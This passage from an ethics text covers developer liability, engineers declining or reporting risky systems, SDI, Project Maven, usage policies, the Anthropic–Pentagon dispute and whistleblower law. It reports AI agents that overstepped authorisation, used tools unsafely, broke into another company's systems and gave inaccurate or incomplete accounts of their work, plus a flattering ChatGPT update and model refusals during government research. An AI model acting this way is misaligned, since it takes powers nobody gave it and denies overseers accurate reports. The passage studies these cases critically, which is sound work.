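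Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm, but only to the extent that they expect to pay for it. Suppose the triage company could prevent ten deaths by spending €2 million on tests, and courts award €500,000 for each death. The company would owe €5 million if every family sued and won. If only one family in five finds out what happened and wins, the company expects to pay €1 million and saves money by skipping the tests. This is probably common with automated decisions, because most people never learn that a program was involved. Even those who joined the suit against Workday may be unable to show that its tools scored them.

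A judgment for damages also does not necessarily mean that the company was careless. A company that tested its diagnostic program carefully may still have to compensate a patient injured by a defect. A careless company may pay nothing because its program's errors led to people losing jobs and loans rather than their health, so its engineers cannot treat the absence of a lawsuit as evidence that they tested the program well enough.

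Courts are also slow. Mobley sued in February 2023, and four years later the judge will still be hearing arguments about who may join the suit. According to Workday, its software processed almost a million applications a day in 2024. If the tools discriminate, only Workday and its customers could have stopped it while the case was pending.

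## Refusing, restricting and withdrawing a system

A developer that doubts its own system can act long before a court does. Suppose an engineer at the software company finds, before the sale, that the benefit program treats old wage records as current. She can refuse to work on it or report the fault, but only the company can rewrite the contract with the agency or postpone the launch.

| Option | Who can take it | What it costs them |
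|---|---|---|
| Decline the work | An engineer, a team or a company | A job or a promotion for the engineer, a contract for the company |
| Limit uses by contract | A company | Customers who want the forbidden use |
| Build in limits | A team, if the company agrees | Development time, and some harmless uses that the limit also blocks |
| Report the risk | Anyone who knows about it | Inside the firm, a manager's goodwill. Outside it, possibly a career |
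| Delay release | A company, often on a team's advice | Revenue, and perhaps a lead over competitors |
| Withdraw the system | A company that still controls the running copies | Refunds, and disruption for people who depend on the system |

If the engineer resigns quietly, the company will probably replace her and ship the program with the fault. A contract term requiring the agency to use current records is better, but the company can enforce it only if it finds out when the agency breaks it. A built-in limit, such as refusing to process any wage record more than thirty days old, protects claimants even if nobody at the agency reads the manual. So the engineer may do more good by staying and arguing for that limit than by leaving. But people can use this argument to stay forever. She can guard against that by deciding beforehand to leave if the company ships the program without the limit.

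### Parnas and missile defence

In May 1985 the office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, asked the computer scientist David Parnas to join an advisory panel on its software. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reports that the panel had nine members and paid $1,000 a day. Parnas consulted for the Navy's research office and did not object to military work in general. He resigned on 28 June and explained why in eight short essays, later published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

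His technical argument was roughly this:

1. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, although the defenders could not know beforehand what either would look like.
2. The enemy would attack the sensors, weapons and computers, so the designers could not predict which parts of the network would still be working.
3. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions without a nuclear attack.
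4. The battle would be over too quickly for programmers to correct errors, or for people to step in.

Parnas thought the third point was especially damaging because of the way software fails. An engineer who tests a bridge under two loads can infer how it will behave under a load in between, since small changes usually have small effects. In a program, one wrong character can completely change what it does, so success in a thousand cases is weak evidence about the next one. Large programs become trustworthy after people have used them for some time and fixed the errors they found. The missile-defence software would get its first realistic use in a war. With no realistic trials before then, the rule of three couldn't put any limit on its failure rate.

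Parnas argued that nobody could justify relying on the system, which did not require him to show that it would fail. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that he told a congressional committee in December that the country could have no confidence that the software would ever work. He also thought a shield that nobody trusted would be dangerous, because the United States would have to keep its own missiles in case the shield failed, and the Soviet Union would build more in case it worked.

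John McCarthy, who had argued with Weizenbaum nine years earlier, wrote that scientists making such claims were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against missile defence (McCarthy, 1985). This is a poor objection to Parnas, an authority on software engineering who had worked on the software of a Navy attack aircraft. The rest of the panel made a better objection, concluding that the system could work if its battle stations acted largely on their own, because engineers could then build and test simpler parts. That would reduce the complexity, but every station would still face decoys that nobody had seen before.

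*SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (Parnas, 1988) criticised scientists who privately doubted the programme's goal but took the money because it would pay for useful research. Parnas held that professionals must answer for their own actions, ask whether a task benefits society, and make sure they are solving the real problem rather than pleasing whoever pays them. He lost some well-paid days of work by resigning, but he kept his university post. An engineer whose only income comes from the project risks far more by resigning. The government continued the programme, though it now had to defend the software in public.

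### The protest over Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

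Parnas had said that the software could not be trusted, but the Google employees would have objected to Maven even if it recognised every vehicle correctly. They might have objected more strongly, since accurate software is more useful for choosing targets. Parnas, as a single panel member, could only resign and explain why, whereas thousands of engineers with scarce skills could cause Google enough trouble that the contract was not worth keeping.

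The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, as people who argue that someone else will build it would have predicted. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, so the protest changed one company's conduct for about seven years. Employees who want a restriction to last longer need one that managers can't change on their own, such as a contract or a law.

### What usage policies require

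Companies that sell general-purpose models publish usage policies that customers must accept to get access. Anthropic's policy of September 2025, OpenAI's of October 2025 and Google's of December 2024 deal directly with high-stakes decisions.

| | An example of what it forbids outright | Where it requires a person | Who that person must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deciding on parole or sentencing | Advice or subjective decisions affecting consumers in fields such as health care, insurance and employment | A qualified professional in the field |
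| OpenAI | Predicting crime solely from someone's traits or profile | High-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, credit, employment and essential government services | Any human reviewer, but a licensed professional for tailored legal or medical advice |
| Google | Tracking people without their consent | Automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in fields such as employment, health care and social welfare | Any human supervisor |

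Anthropic has the strictest rule about who must review a decision, but applies it only where the model's output reaches consumers. A company selling a tool for caseworkers might argue that the tool's output reaches only the agency. OpenAI's and Google's policies clearly cover benefit claims, but would allow a reviewer with no training in disability law.

All three companies treat a human reviewer as the main safeguard, but none of their policies specifies how much time the reviewer needs or how many errors she should catch. An agency could comply by having one caseworker approve 400 refusals a day. The companies could ask large customers in these fields to first measure what share of errors their reviewers catch, as a developer of a finished application should.

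Enforcement works best against misuse that shows up in a request. The companies scan traffic automatically, investigate suspicious accounts and suspend offenders. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists from using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. Anthropic also said it had disrupted a group linked to Iran that was seeking targeting recommendations for attacks on American naval forces. But a request to assess a disability claim looks the same whether a doctor will study the answer or nobody will. To find out, the model's maker would have to ask the agency, audit it or hear from a claimant.

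### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A government can object to a usage limit as well as break it. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense had two main restrictions: the department could not use the company's technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for domestic mass surveillance of Americans, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report: DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic*. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a change in the terms of all the department's AI contracts. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department sought to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to give up the two limits, and on 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

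Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but said current models were not reliable enough for them. He argued that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, because AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

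According to NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon's Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk*, the department said it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose but insisted that it, not a private company, should decide what its tools can safely do. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described the restrictions more broadly. He complained in a CNBC interview, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms also excluded battlefield management and weapons development, which are much of what defence contractors do. The department also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

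#### Whether a company should limit an elected government

A company that can forbid lawful military uses of a technology gains some control over defence policy without answering to the public for it. Voters can remove a government that fights badly or spies on them, but they can't remove Anthropic's managers. Rifle manufacturers don't usually restrict when an army may fire their weapons.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that when a company declines to sell something, the government can still buy it elsewhere, build it, or pass a law. This is convincing as long as there are other suppliers. If only three or four companies could make such models and all of them refused, their managers would together decide what the army could do. The reply also doesn't address the department's worry about operations. Commanders need to know before a mission what the system will refuse, and they can learn more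 from a clear contract term than from a refusal trained into the model that nobody has yet triggered.

The objection is weaker against the limit on weapons than against the one on surveillance. A developer knows more than its customers about how its model fails, so Anthropic was well placed to warn that Claude was not ready to choose targets. The department could challenge that warning with its own tests. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons would want the limit to remain even if Claude passed them. Engineers have no comparable expertise about how much surveillance a free country should allow. Anthropic can still refuse to take part in what it thinks is wrong, as a person can, but it has no special claim to settle the question for everyone else.

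Even opponents of surveillance may not want a company to decide whether it is allowed. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that Congress has failed to pass safeguards and left people's privacy to "the whims of private companies". Amodei's successor could drop the limit on surveillance as easily as Google dropped its pledge.

The democratic objection justifies replacing Anthropic, but the designation needs further justification because it also lets the department stop its contractors from using Claude on its projects. The government argues that a refusal inside a contractor's system could disrupt the same operation. This argument is reasonable for a targeting system but much less so for a contractor's payroll system.

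#### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the suit against Workday, struck down one of the designations in August. She wrote that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" (Fortune, 2026). Her ruling did not require anyone to buy Claude, and she called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" (MeriTalk).

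On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this court applied a statute covering manipulation by "any person", whereas the statute before Lin concerns sabotage by an adversary. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer some questions from one agency's researchers, and partly on Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The majority also concluded that the contract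 dispute, not Anthropic's public statements about AI safety, had prompted the order.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

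Anthropic estimates its lost business at billions of dollars, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that no court has confirmed the figure. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A small developer with one government customer might not survive the same refusal, so it would have a strong reason to accept whatever terms the government offered.

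### Delaying, shelving and withdrawing

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model itself did with the authority people gave it, whereas Anthropic had been restricting what a customer could do with a model. OpenAI had planned to release Astra, which could carry out long tasks with little human help, in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", and that it also fell short in how it told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done.

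Suppose the benefits agency asks such an agent to list the claims that depend on old wage records. If the agent also changes the records and reopens the claims, it has used a power that nobody gave it, even if every change is correct. If it then reports only that it made a list, the caseworker won't know about the changes and so can't reverse them. Oversight responsibility, in Kuflik's sense, depends on people being able to review what a machine has done, so inaccurate reports do as much damage as exceeding its authority does.

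Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. An agent that asks permission before opening each file is safe but nearly useless, so developers will always be tempted to let it ask less often. They could reduce the conflict by limiting the agent's access. If the agency gives the agent a read-only copy of the records, the agent can persist without changing anyone's claim.

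OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, calls rare for a major AI company. OpenAI had already slowed the release of its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in August because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

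OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had given a similar fault as one reason for shelving GPT-6.1. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show how much OpenAI had improved on the shelved model. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders have to take its word that GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 passed.

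Withdrawing a system after release is easy only if the company runs it on its own computers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users excessively. It could not have done this if people had downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When OpenAI delayed a downloadable model that July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for more testing: "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). A company that publishes its model's weights therefore needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand than one that can switch its model off.

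Switching a system off can also hurt people. If the software company disables the benefit program overnight, the agency may be unable to pay anyone on Friday. The company could disable only the program's power to refuse claims and let approvals continue, which would leave far fewer people without money while it fixes the fault.

### When to report outside the firm

An engineer may ask for a delay and lose the argument. The ACM Code asks her to consider reporting a risk above her leaders, but it gives her less guidance on going to a regulator or a journalist. The philosopher Richard De George proposed conditions for this in 1981, in an article about Ford engineers and the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. Reporting outside the firm is permissible, he argued, if the first three conditions hold, and obligatory if all five do:

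1. The firm's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, she has exhausted the internal channels, usually up to the board.
4. She has, or can get, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

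The engineer who found the wage-record fault could probably meet the fourth condition with her test results. The fifth would be harder to meet, because an agency that has already paid for the program may ignore her. De George concluded that the Ford engineers had no duty to go public, and many people find this too lenient towards engineers who know that a product will kill someone. But a duty to give up one's career for a small chance of success would be very demanding.

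The third condition may be too strict for automated decisions. If the program wrongly refuses 100 claims a day and the internal process takes three months, about 9,000 people will lose their benefits before she may speak. A more sensible condition would require her to use internal channels only when they could work in time. The philosopher Michael Davis raised a more basic difficulty in 1996. Whistleblowers often prevent little harm, so it is hard to explain why they should act with a theory based on preventing harm. He based the duty on complicity instead, so that an employee should speak if silence would make her part of a serious wrong. This applies more clearly to the engineer who wrote the faulty code than to a colleague who overheard her.

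### What protection AI employees have

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are not enough because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements added to the problem. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it.

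California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It protects employees whose job at a developer of the largest models includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the firm if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act does not protect employees who go straight to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

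The Act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A fault that wrongly refuses thousands of disability claims one at a time would not qualify, and the company that built the benefit program is not a frontier developer. The company's engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider group of AI workers.

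The EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Unlike De George, the directive lets them go to the authorities without first reporting inside the firm, and it protects them if they go public when the danger is imminent. But an engineer can only report breaches of duties that already apply, and the main duties for benefit programs do not begin until December 2027.
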